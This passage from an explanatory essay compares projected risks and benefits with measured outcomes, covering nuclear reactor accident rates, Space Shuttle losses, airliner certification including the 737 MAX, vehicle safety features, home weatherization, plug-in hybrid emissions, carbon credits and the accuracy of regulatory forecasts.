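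The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps no comprehensive historical record of core-damage accidents, so researchers make their own lists. Wheatley and colleagues count five: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count Fukushima once and add a 1967 accident near Dumfries in Scotland, which makes four. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Since 2012 the world's reactors have run for about 6,000 more reactor-years without a core-damage accident, bringing the total to about 21,000 reactor-years. The table applies the same Poisson test to every list, assuming that the true rate was Rasmussen's one in 20,000.

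| List | Accidents | Chance of at least that many by the end of 2012 | Chance of at least that many by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | 8 | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 70,000 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one event | 6 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 220 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 1 in 130 | 1 in 45 |
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 11 |

The 1975 figure looks too low on every list, by a factor of about three on the shortest and nearly eight on the longest. With three accidents, the gap could still plausibly be due to chance. The reactors at Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent also had graphite cores, unlike the American water-cooled reactors that Rasmussen's team had studied. Just after Three Mile Island, *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the study's prediction with the record of water-cooled reactors,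 including the US Navy's. It concluded that the central estimate could not be too low by more than a factor of four, which still looks about right.

Benjamin and colleagues have a good explanation for why there have been more accidents than Rasmussen's team calculated in 1975. Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room lacked instruments that would have shown the operators what was happening, a problem the calculation had not included. At Chernobyl the operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. In their view, only Fukushima came from a known kind of risk, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what Rasmussen's team predicted. On this reading, the team estimated the risks it included well, and the additional accidents came from risks it had left out.

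### The regulator's reply

The commission's staff object to dividing the world's accidents by the world's reactor-years. Their objections appear in Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, which grew out of questions and answers about the method that a commissioner, George Apostolakis, ordered after Fukushima. The method treats accidents as "exchangeable", meaning that any reactor in any year was equally likely to have had them, although reactors differ in cooling systems, in the number and position of their generators, and in exposure to floods and earthquakes. Among American boiling-water reactors alone, the calculated risks differ twentyfold. Plants have also changed a great deal since Three Mile Island, so old accidents may be a poor guide to present risk.

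Siu and colleagues also count American reactors separately and find one accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. One accident is too few to give a precise rate, and their statistical estimate runs from one per 100,000 reactor-years to one per 1,250. The calculated figures for 61 American reactors run from about one in 250,000, which is below that range, to one in 10,000. Their average is about one in 20,000, which is within the range and the same as Rasmussen's figure. At that average rate, the chance of at least one accident was 17% in 3,840 reactor-years, and it is about 22% in the 5,000 or so that American reactors have now run. The 1975 study described American reactors, so the record within its scope does not refute it.

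The estimated accident rate depends heavily on which reactors are grouped together. Siu and colleagues list published estimates that range from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years, for American reactors at inland sites, to one in 500, for boiling-water reactors of Fukushima's general type. Each grouping is defensible, but researchers chose them all after they knew where the accidents had happened. The staff's argument also makes the calculations hard to test. If no reactor is enough like another to be counted with it, an accident can count against a calculation only at the plant where it happens, when a forecast for that plant is no longer needed. Siu and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that a large gap between the calculations and the world record should prompt analysts to re-examine their models.

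Because accidents are scarce, analysts also estimate risk from near misses. They estimate the probability that each near miss would have ended in core damage if other things had also gone wrong, then add up those probabilities and divide by reactor-years. Wheatley and colleagues did this for the American fleet and found that the estimated rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, when the commission ordered new equipment and training. Using a similar method, the commission itself estimated a rate of about one accident in 430 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979, more than 40 times Rasmussen's figure. The estimated rate for current American plants is below one in 10,000 reactor-years and perhaps as low as one in 100,000, in line with their operators' calculations.

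The total of near-miss probabilities is the best evidence that the calculations for today's plants are roughly right, but it isn't independent of them, because the probability assigned to each near miss comes from the same kind of model. The total also omits near misses that the models overlook and rare floods that have not yet caused a near miss.

Rose and Sweeting, who studied lesser accidents and incidents as well as meltdowns, found weaker signs of learning. In one list, the yearly chance of an accident or incident per reactor fell from about 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010, but a shorter list compiled by *The Guardian* showed no trend after the first few years. Assuming no improvement, they forecast about three more meltdowns in 25 years, with a range from 0.8 to 7.7. At that rate, reactors should have had about 1.7 meltdowns since 2011. They have had none, which would happen by chance almost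 one time in five.

### Claims below one in a million

Raju calculated the probability that vendors' safety claims for new reactor designs are right, given the world accident record, and got values as small as 1 in 10³¹. When he assumed that reactor safety improves exponentially with experience and counted Fukushima as one event, the claim for the EPR still had a probability of only about 1 in 100 billion. He calls this result robust, but his second model assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the first ones. The EPR's claim requires them to be more than 500 times safer than the historical average, so the model nearly rules out the claim before any data are considered.

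EPRs and AP1000s have together run for well under a hundred reactor-years, and none has had a core-damage accident. That record is too short to distinguish an accident rate of one in a million per reactor-year from one in a thousand, so the vendors' claimed accident rates are untested and will remain so for a very long time.

Raju's evidence about the vendors' behaviour is more persuasive. A 2010 Indian law allowed a reactor's operator to recover some compensation from the supplier if defective equipment caused a disaster, and capped total compensation at about 25 billion rupees. If a supplier faced one accident in 10 million reactor-years, the full liability would cost it an average of 2,500 rupees per reactor per year, about $40 at the time. American and French companies refused to sell reactors on those terms. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, or that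 courts are unpredictable. Still, firms that believed the accident figure would have had little reason to lose a large market over that liability.

In January 2011 the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, made a claim that a single accident could disprove. It said that even a severe core melt with a breached containment could not cause "a major radiological disaster from any Western reactor design". Two months later, American-designed reactors at Fukushima Daiichi released radioactive material across north-eastern Japan. The association eventually conceded that the claim "did not apply to all" Western designs.

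### The Space Shuttle

Managers at NASA, the US space agency, put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight. NASA's engineers thought it was nearer 1 in 100. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003. By the last flight, in 2011, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate about 1,500 times the managers' estimate. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' rate and 39% at the engineers' rate.

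The managers' number did not come from a probabilistic risk assessment. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, because the record included early mistakes that engineers later fixed. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100 per rocket, and each Shuttle used two. NASA officials answered that crewed vehicles were different, so that "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

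Because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium, NASA had to estimate the chance of an accident that would scatter the plutonium. According to Harry Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the first study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, which NASA then replaced with an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions. An internal analysis at NASA's Johnson Space Center put the probability of a booster failure, the kind of accident that destroyed Challenger, lower still, at 1 in 100,000.

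According to Jones, an overly pessimistic calculation helps explain why NASA's managers came to trust careful design more than risk calculations. During the Apollo programme, a risk assessment put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them safely at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator feared that such numbers could do "irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Apollo then landed crews on six of its seven attempts, which shows that calculated risks are not always too low. NASA brought risk assessment back after Challenger.

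Once NASA had a full model, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used knowledge from 30 years of flights to estimate the Shuttle's risk at each stage. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) cites two of the results, a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight, in 1981, and 1 in 90 for one of the last. A newspaper account reposted by Pearlman (2011) in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16. The difference between these early estimates is small compared with their distance from the managers' figure. At 1 in 10, the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in the first 25 flights was about 27%, so NASA was somewhat lucky to lose only Challenger by then.

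Hamlin found that the risk barely changed over those 25 flights, because nobody was working on its main causes. It later fell in steps, mostly after an accident had exposed a cause. Benjamin and colleagues, who reproduce her results, attribute one increase of about 80% to a change in the insulating foam on the Shuttle's fuel tank. NASA had to stop applying the foam with Freon, the trade name for Midgley's refrigerants, and more foam then broke off and struck the spacecraft. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia that led to its destruction.

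John Shannon, the Shuttle's programme manager, said in the newspaper account that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Benjamin and colleagues' recalculation of the early risk, which leaves out the lessons of the two accidents, partly supports him. They estimate that even a detailed assessment just before Challenger would have put the risk at roughly 1 in 50, about a fifth of the true figure. But NASA could easily have known that 1 in 100,000 was wrong, because one earlier analysis had already produced 1 in 35 and the booster record alone pointed to something like 1 in 25 or 1 in 50.

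The same researchers compared several families of rocket to see how much unknown or underrated risk each started with. The early Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets failed about ten times as often as expected from their known weaknesses, and the American Atlas failed about three times as often as expected. The Delta rocket failed no more often than expected. Its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed on five of its first ten launches. Thor's flights had already exposed its unexpected weaknesses, and the designers had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

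### Airliners

Aircraft designers build on their predecessors far more than rocket designers do, and their calculations have a much better record. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that failure analyses must show that the chance of a failure or combination of failures destroying the aircraft is no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from the accident record. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators decided that a new design should have no more than one system-caused catastrophe in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred different ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

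No manufacturer could verify by testing that a critical system fails less than once in a billion hours, because a hundred aircraft flying day and night would need more than 1,100 years to accumulate that many. But airlines can check the claim in service, because the world's jet fleet flew more than 500 million hours in the 2010s. The allowance for that decade, for all aircraft systems together, was about 50 catastrophes. The claim held, since the actual number was a handful, even including accidents in which a faulty instrument confused the crew. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, also concludes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that critical systems in airliners fail less than once in a billion hours.

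Downer (2016), in *The Aviation Paradox*, explains why the success of risk predictions for new aircraft should be surprising. The calculations have the same weaknesses as those for a new reactor, since analysts may overlook a way the system could fail or treat two failures as independent when they are not. He thinks the predictions succeed because the aircraft are hardly new. Manufacturers change designs slowly, and most of each model has already flown on earlier ones for tens of millions of hours. When something goes wrong, investigators find the cause and the whole fleet gets the repair. The calculation therefore relies mainly on what was learned from earlier aircraft in service. In *Rational Accidents*, he argues that other industries cannot easily copy this result because they lack that history.

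His account implies that aviation's calculations are likely to be wrong where a part is really new. Raju mentions such a case, the Boeing 787, which was the first large airliner to rely on lithium-ion batteries for its main electrical backup. During certification, Boeing estimated that a battery would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the estimated rate. Had the estimate been right, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 74,000. Nobody died, but regulators grounded the fleet in January 2013, and Boeing redesigned the battery and its casing.

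### The Boeing 737 MAX

A more serious failure came from an assumption about pilots. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to lift the nose in certain manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings repeatedly triggered it on two flights, which crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

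The permitted rate of a failure on an airliner depends on how bad its consequences would be. A catastrophic failure may occur at most once in a billion flight hours and must not result from any single fault. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and once in 100,000 for a "major" one. Boeing's hazard analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted command from MCAS, a flight-control function, and correct it within seconds. On that assumption the failure rated no worse than "major" in normal flight, so Boeing did not have to show that it would happen less than once in a billion hours, and a single sensor was reliable enough.

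Boeing had evidence against the assumption. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The crews in 2018 and 2019 faced worse conditions than that pilot because the faulty sensor also set off several other alarms at the same time. Boeing had in effect treated the software fault and the pilots' failure to correct it as nearly independent events, but one sensor caused both the fault and much of the confusion. Fukushima's generators also failed together because of a shared cause.

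The Boeing 737 MAX had flown at most about two million hours when regulators grounded it. At one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the chance of two crashes in that time would have been about 1 in 500,000. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration calculated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

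The MAX partly fits Downer's explanation, because its MCAS software was the new part of an old design. But it also shows a risk of building on old designs. Airlines wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing wanted to sell it on that basis. Boeing therefore had a reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. Similarity to the previous model normally makes an airliner's behaviour predictable, but here the wish to preserve that similarity kept pilots from learning about MCAS.

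### Why airliners are different

Engineers can check their risk calculations for airliners against far more operating experience than they have for reactors or the Space Shuttle. The world's reactors have run for about 21,000 reactor-years since the 1950s, or 184 million hours. Before the pandemic, jet airliners flew that many hours in under four years. They make as many flights in a few minutes as the Shuttle made in 30 years. Accidents reveal a mistaken estimate for an airliner within a few years, as they did for the 737 MAX. A mistaken estimate for a reactor can go undetected for decades, and the designs in use change before anyone can settle whether it was right.

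Aviation experience is also more uniform, since an airline may fly hundreds of nearly identical aircraft and a manufacturer may sell thousands. As Siu and colleagues point out, reactors differ too much for the world total to describe any one of them, but those differences also leave a reactor's designers with little direct evidence for their own risk estimates. NASA had only five Shuttles that flew in space and was still modifying them at the end of the program.

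Aviation also learned from accidents. In 1929 there were 51 fatal crashes of commercial aircraft, about one for every million miles flown. In a *Book Review* of a study of airline safety, Downer estimates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Each of those early crashes killed a few people, and investigators could study the wreckage and change the next aircraft. The nuclear industry has had to learn from a handful of meltdowns and a larger number of near misses, because no country would have tolerated 51 meltdowns in a year while engineers worked out what they had overlooked.

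## Projected savings and lives saved against measured ones

Road deaths are so common that researchers can check a forecast about car safety even sooner than one about airliners. More than 30,000 people have died on American roads in almost every year of the past half-century, and since 1975 the government has kept a file on every fatal crash. Gas and electricity meters supply similar records for forecasts about energy. Researchers can therefore compare many projected benefits with a later measurement of the same quantity:

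measured-to-projected ratio = measured benefit ÷ projected benefit.

A ratio of 1 means that the technology delivered the full projected benefit, and 0.4 means that it delivered two-fifths of it. A ratio above 1 means that the forecast was too cautious, and one below 0 means that the technology did harm. The ratio shows the size and direction of the forecast's error, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of what would have happened without the technology.

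### Air bags

The numerical predictions about air bags came mainly from a regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which began trying to require automatic crash protection in 1970. Most carmakers resisted, and in 1983 the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the air bag.

In 1974 NHTSA predicted that air bags would cut the risk of death by 32% for people not wearing seat belts and save 9,000 lives a year. In 1977 it raised the estimated risk reduction to 40%. Kahane (2015) explains in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a history published by NHTSA, that air bags had protected dummies in test cars that hit a wall at 35 miles per hour. The agency's analysts therefore assumed that air bags would prevent nearly every death in frontal crashes up to that severity, regardless of what had killed people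 in such crashes.

Before the final rule in 1984, two NHTSA analysts separately read about 800 files on unbelted front-seat occupants who had died. They judged that 72 to 77% would probably have died even with an air bag, because they had hit the side of the car, been thrown out, burned or drowned, or because the car had collapsed around them. By that estimate, air bags could have saved at most 23 to 28%. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) still gave a range of 20 to 40% for the air bag alone, with a top figure well above the analysts' maximum.

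To measure the real effect, NHTSA needed to know how many drivers would have died without an air bag. For several years many cars had an air bag for the driver but not for the front passenger, so the passenger could serve as the comparison. Kahane gives the counts for crashes in which both seats were occupied and at least one of the two people died. In cars without air bags, 22,535 drivers and 24,168 passengers died, a ratio of 0.932. In cars with only a driver's air bag, 3,654 drivers and 4,420 passengers died, a ratio of 0.827. The driver's air bag therefore cut drivers' deaths by 1 − 0.827 ÷ 0.932, or 11%. A second method, which compared frontal crashes with other crashes, gave 13%, and the agency settled on 12%. Its three earlier analyses had given 11 or 12%.

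The projections were about unbelted drivers, for whom the measured cut was 14%. That is 0.44 times the 1974 forecast, 0.35 times the 1977 forecast, and between 0.35 and 0.7 times the 1984 forecast, which was a range.

The projected number of lives saved was further off than the projected percentage. Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, traced the 1984 error to three inputs: the air bag's effectiveness, the underlying death rate and the share of people wearing belts. The 1984 analysis assumed that 12.5% of people would wear belts. By 2012, 86% did, and a belted driver benefits less from an air bag. The 1984 rule probably contributed to the rise in belt use, because it offered to drop the requirement for automatic protection if states with two-thirds of the population made belts compulsory. Thompson and colleagues' results imply a ratio of 0.4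 for drivers' air bags and about 0.25 for the addition of passengers' air bags. They still judged air bags a reasonable investment.

Contrary to what was promised, early air bags killed more children than they saved. An air bag inflates fast enough to kill a small passenger sitting close to it. NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved about 1,664 people by November 1996, but they had also killed at least 32 children, 19 drivers and an adult passenger in crashes that were not severe. In head-on impacts, the early designs made an infant in a rear-facing seat about five and a half times as likely to die. Kahane estimated statistically that air bags caused a net 172 additional child deaths from 1993 to 2008, and investigators who examined crashes one at a time had confirmed 171. Because the two methods have little in common, their agreement is good evidence that the number is right.

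### Antilock brakes and stability control

Antilock brakes release and reapply themselves many times a second in an emergency stop, so the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. In NHTSA's track tests, cars with the system hardly ever spun, and on most surfaces they stopped in a shorter distance than a trained driver could manage without it. The main exception was gravel, where stops were 28% longer than when the driver slammed on ordinary brakes and slid.

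The agency's engineers expected antilock brakes to reduce collisions and the number of cars leaving the road. They never estimated how many lives this would save, so only the direction of each prediction can be checked. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, compared car models from just before and just after they gained antilock brakes. To adjust for other differences, they used crashes that brakes could hardly have affected, such as those in which the car was parked. Antilock brakes cut all police-reported car crashes by 6%, and multi-vehicle crashes in which the car's driver was at fault by 17%. Fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists fell by 13%, but fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%. Fatal crashes overall fell by 1%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

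In the early 1990s, researchers suspected that drivers felt the brake pedal shudder and let go of it. Safety campaigns taught people to "stomp, stay, and steer". Yet NHTSA's *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) covers only crashes from 1995 onwards, after the campaigns had started, and still shows an increase in fatal run-off-road crashes. Unfamiliarity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Drivers may also have driven less carefully because they felt safer, an effect called risk compensation. A test track can show what a car does when an expert brakes on cue, but not most of what ordinary drivers do before and during a crash.

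Electronic stability control uses similar hardware to brake individual wheels when a car begins to skid. In 2007 NHTSA projected that it would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for SUVs, and save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every car and light truck had it. The agency expected it to prevent 71% of rollovers in single-vehicle car crashes and 84% in SUV crashes.

Four years later, NHTSA reported that fatal rollovers had fallen by 56% in cars and 74% in light trucks and vans. The ratios of measured to projected reductions are about 0.8 and 0.9, but the comparison is imperfect because the evaluation counted only fatal rollovers and grouped SUVs with other light trucks. Light trucks with the system were also 20% less likely to be in a fatal crash of any kind. A later NHTSA evaluation again found significantly fewer rollovers.

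The projected number of lives saved is harder to check because it assumed that all vehicles on the road had stability control. NHTSA estimates that the system saved more than 7,000 people from 2011 to 2015, or about 1,400 a year, but many vehicles still lacked it then. NHTSA (2007) also credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of the projected lives saved a year, because carmakers already planned to fit the system to 71% of new vehicles by 2011.

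The forecast did well, probably because NHTSA made it after carmakers had been selling stability control for years. The agency calculated its percentages from real crashes involving cars that had the technology. In 1977 it had few real crashes with air bags to study and relied on crash-test dummies.

### Insulating homes

The US government's Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation and draught-proofing in poor households. An auditor first enters the details of the house into an engineering model, which projects how much energy each improvement will save. A government laboratory developed the model and had no commercial interest in selling insulation.

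Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2015), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, tested the projections on about 30,000 Michigan households. They could not fairly refuse insulation to eligible families, so they chose some households at random and pressed them to apply, with visits, phone calls and help with the forms. About 6% of these households ended up with a weatherized home, against about 1% of the rest. The two groups were otherwise alike, so

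saving per weatherized home = difference in average energy use ÷ difference in the share weatherized.

The share of homes weatherized differed by five percentage points between the two groups. If weatherization cuts a home's energy use by 15%, the groups' average use would differ by only 0.75%, which is why the economists needed so many households.

The model projected about 2.5 times the energy savings that the meters recorded. The work cost about twice as much as the saved energy was worth, and the average return on the investment was about −9.5% a year. In the version the economists published in 2018, projected savings were more than three times the measured savings.

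The economists measured indoor temperatures and found no significant rise. This is evidence against the rebound effect, a common defence of such models, in which people may heat a better-insulated house more and so gain comfort instead of lower bills. The error more likely came from the model, or perhaps from poor workmanship.

Green Building Advisor, a trade publication, objected to newspaper headlines that presented the result as proof that efficiency improvements in general do not pay. The objection is fair, since the study covered one programme for poor households in one state. But other programmes also saved less than projected. In Illinois, more than 9,800 weatherized homes achieved on average 51% of their projected savings, and a Wisconsin utility's programme achieved 58%.

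### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid car has a battery that the owner charges from the mains and a petrol or diesel engine for longer trips. The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, so a low official figure is worth money to the manufacturer. The official figure depends on the utility factor, which is the share of driving that the regulators assume to be electric. Roughly,

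official emissions = (1 − utility factor) × emissions with the engine running.

Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 160 grams of CO2 per kilometre when running on its engine. With a utility factor of 75%, meaning that 75% of its distance is assumed to be driven on electricity, its official figure is 40 grams. If the owner drives only a quarter of the distance on electricity, the car emits 120 grams per kilometre, three times the official figure.

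New cars registered in the EU since 2021 have had to carry a meter that records the fuel they burn, and the European Commission compared the readings with the cars' official emissions figures. Ynet's *Plug-in hybrids pollute 3.5 times more than reported, study reveals* reports the results for a sample of 600,000 vehicles of all types. Plug-in hybrids emitted an average of 139 grams of CO2 per kilometre, compared with an official figure of 40. Petrol and diesel cars exceeded their official figures by only about 20%.

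These figures measure emissions, so they have to be converted into savings before they can be compared with the other ratios. Compared with a petrol car that officially emits 150 grams per kilometre but really emits 186, the average plug-in hybrid saves 110 grams per kilometre on paper and 47 on the road, a ratio of about 0.4. On this comparison, plug-in hybrids do reduce emissions, but by less than half as much as promised.

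Transport & Environment (2025), a campaign group that opposes counting plug-in hybrids as green cars, used the same official data and found that the gap had widened from 3.5 times the official figure for cars registered in 2021 to 4.9 times for those registered in 2023. It attributes most of the gap to the utility factor, which assumed 84% electric driving when the real share was about 27%. Those shares support this explanation, since they mean the engine does 73% of the driving instead of 16%, or 4.6 times as much. Newer plug-in hybrids have bigger batteries, and the formula gives cars with a longer electric range a higher utility factor, whether or not their owners charge them more often.

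Researchers with less of a stake in the argument got similar results. The Driven's *Real-world fuel consumption of plug-in hybrids is 300% higher than official ratings* (2026) describes a study by three German institutes of about a million plug-in hybrids, which found that real fuel use was four times the official value. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which helped expose Volkswagen's diesel cheating, analysed data from about 8 million cars of all types in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026). It put plug-in hybrids' real emissions at about five times the official figure. According to newmobility.news (2026), the EU adjusted its formula in 2025 to assume less electric driving, and a further correction is due.

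Regulators and manufacturers share responsibility for the error. Regulators wrote the formula, and the law requires manufacturers to publish the result. But manufacturers chose to build cars that did well under the formula, and they benefited from it.

### Carbon credits

The developer of a carbon-credit project, such as distributing efficient cookstoves or protecting a forest, estimates how much would have been emitted without the project, subtracts what the project emits, and receives a credit to sell for each ton of the difference. An outside auditor checks the claim, but the developer earns more if the estimate of emissions without the project is higher.

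*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) draws on 14 studies that tested 2,346 credited projects against a comparison group or by a similarly rigorous method, and on 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The credited projects account for almost a billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in credits, about a fifth of all credits ever issued. The paper estimates that less than 16% of those projects' credits represent real reductions.

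The share of credited emission reductions that projects actually achieved varied widely by project type. It was 68% for destroying HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that refrigerant factories produce as waste. It was 25% for preventing deforestation, 16% for destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas, and 11% for cookstoves. Probst and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction for wind farms or improved forest management, which could mean a small effect or none.

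HFC-23 probably scored highest because it is the easiest case in which to know what would have happened without the credits. A factory has no reason to destroy the gas unless somebody pays or orders it to, whereas a wind farm may well be built anyway. Credits for industrial gases can still be abused. Some Russian plants generated more waste gas once credits had made it profitable to destroy, which probably helps explain the poor figure for sulphur hexafluoride.

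*10 New Insights in Climate Science* says that developers choose favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions. It also names adverse selection as a cause, meaning that a credit scheme attracts the projects whose benefits its rules overstate most.

The next table puts the benefit projections side by side.

| Projected benefit | Who made the projection | Compared with | Measured ÷ projected |
|---|---|---|---|
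| Air bags, cut in deaths of unbelted drivers (1977) | regulator, from crash tests | passengers without an air bag | 0.35 |
| Air bags, the same (1984) | regulator, from crash files | passengers without an air bag | 0.35 to 0.7 |
| Stability control, cut in rollovers (2007) | regulator, from real crashes | vehicles without it | about 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Michigan weatherization, energy saved | government engineering model | households not pressed to apply | 0.4 or less |
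| Plug-in hybrids, carbon dioxide saved | carmakers, using the EU's formula | a typical petrol car | about 0.4 |
| Carbon-credit projects, emissions avoided | project developers | similar places or firms without a project | under 0.16 |

### Forecasting what a rule will cost

Every ratio in the table is below 1, but everyone who made those projections was promoting or administering what they assessed. Forecasters who estimate a rule's burden instead of its benefit usually overestimate that burden.

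In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) found 25 environmental and workplace-safety rules that had both a regulator's advance cost estimate and a detailed later study, usually by an independent analyst. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure fell within its stated range or within 25% of the estimate. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated it for two. The final version (2000) covered 28 rules, with 14 overestimates and three underestimates.

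Some rules cost less than expected because companies did not comply, or because there was less pollution to remove than the regulator had thought. As Harrington and colleagues put it, "Society pays less, and it gets less." The cost of removing each unit of pollution is a better test of whether the forecasters understood the technology. Forecasts of that cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Those by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed no consistent bias, with three too high, four too low and four accurate.

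The clearest overestimates came with rules that let companies find their own way to comply. Harrington and colleagues found that regulators had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight rules in their study that used tradable permits, fees or similar incentives. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, Midgley's refrigerants, was one of them. In its 1986 analysis, the agency did not foresee that HFC-134a could replace the main refrigerant, and nobody then had a commercial process for making it. Within a few years, most new American cars used it in their air conditioners.

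In the 1970s, regulators were considering a strict limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle. Farmers were expected to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals to meet it. When the government eventually adopted the limit, farmers changed their practices and had to destroy only three cows.

Companies facing regulation overestimate its costs by more than the regulator does. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1980 comparison of forecast and actual pollution-control spending by industrial sector. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. When acid-rain controls were under debate, industry estimates of the cost of removing a ton of sulphur dioxide ran as high as $1,500. In the late 1990s, permits to emit a ton sold for about $150. Companies gain if a rule looks expensive, but they also may not know how cheaply they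 can comply until they have to try.

Forecasters err in the opposite direction when they want to build something. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of rail projects in eight American cities, which found that local officials had grossly overestimated ridership and underestimated costs. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and bridges, is said to have routinely understated costs to win approval and then asked for more money once construction began.

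Forecasters therefore do not share a general optimism about technology. They tend to err in the direction that helps their case.

### Forecasting what a rule will achieve

*Validating Regulatory Analysis* (2005), from the White House budget office (OMB), compiled 47 federal rules issued from 1975 to 1996 and scored benefits as well as costs, using the same 25% margin.

| | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Not estimated |
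|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 18 | 19 | 2 | 8 |
| Costs | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 |

The benefit estimates look more accurate than they were because 12 of the 18 accurate ones were for pesticide bans. OMB counted these as accurate by definition, since a ban that stays in force removes exactly the amount of pesticide it covers. Regulators overestimated the benefits of 19 of the other 27 rules. Three workplace-safety rules, on logging, scaffolding and electric power generation, had no measurable benefit. OMB thought the overestimates fitted the theory that organisations produce information favourable to their own actions.

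NHTSA had the best record of any agency, and it was the only one to underestimate benefits. Reflective tape on heavy trucks delivered two to three times the benefit NHTSA had projected, and side-impact protection for light trucks delivered twice the projected benefit. NHTSA also made one of the larger overestimates. The extra brake light in a car's rear window delivered an eighth of the projected benefit and cost twice as much as expected. OMB still considered the light very cost-effective because it is cheap, so a product can be worth buying even when its benefit falls far short of the forecast.

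OMB also has some reason to find the benefits of other agencies' rules exaggerated, because its job includes restraining those rules. John Graham, one of the three researchers who checked the air bag estimates, was running its regulatory office when it published the review. However, the overall pattern does not depend on OMB. Resources for the Future, the research institute where Harrington and his colleagues worked, later reviewed another set of environmental rules. According to the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, it found that regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten out of 22 rules, underestimated six and got six about right, which is a milder bias than OMB found.

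### Projections that nobody checks

OMB's 47 rules make up less than a tenth of the major rules of the period, and its staff did not know why researchers had chosen them. Agencies have little incentive to check their own forecasts, since the results may embarrass them. Harrington and colleagues could not find usable later data for several rules that experts had recommended. A follow-up also needs a number to check, and the promise that antilock brakes would make cars safer did not include one, so it appears in no count of accurate or inaccurate projections.

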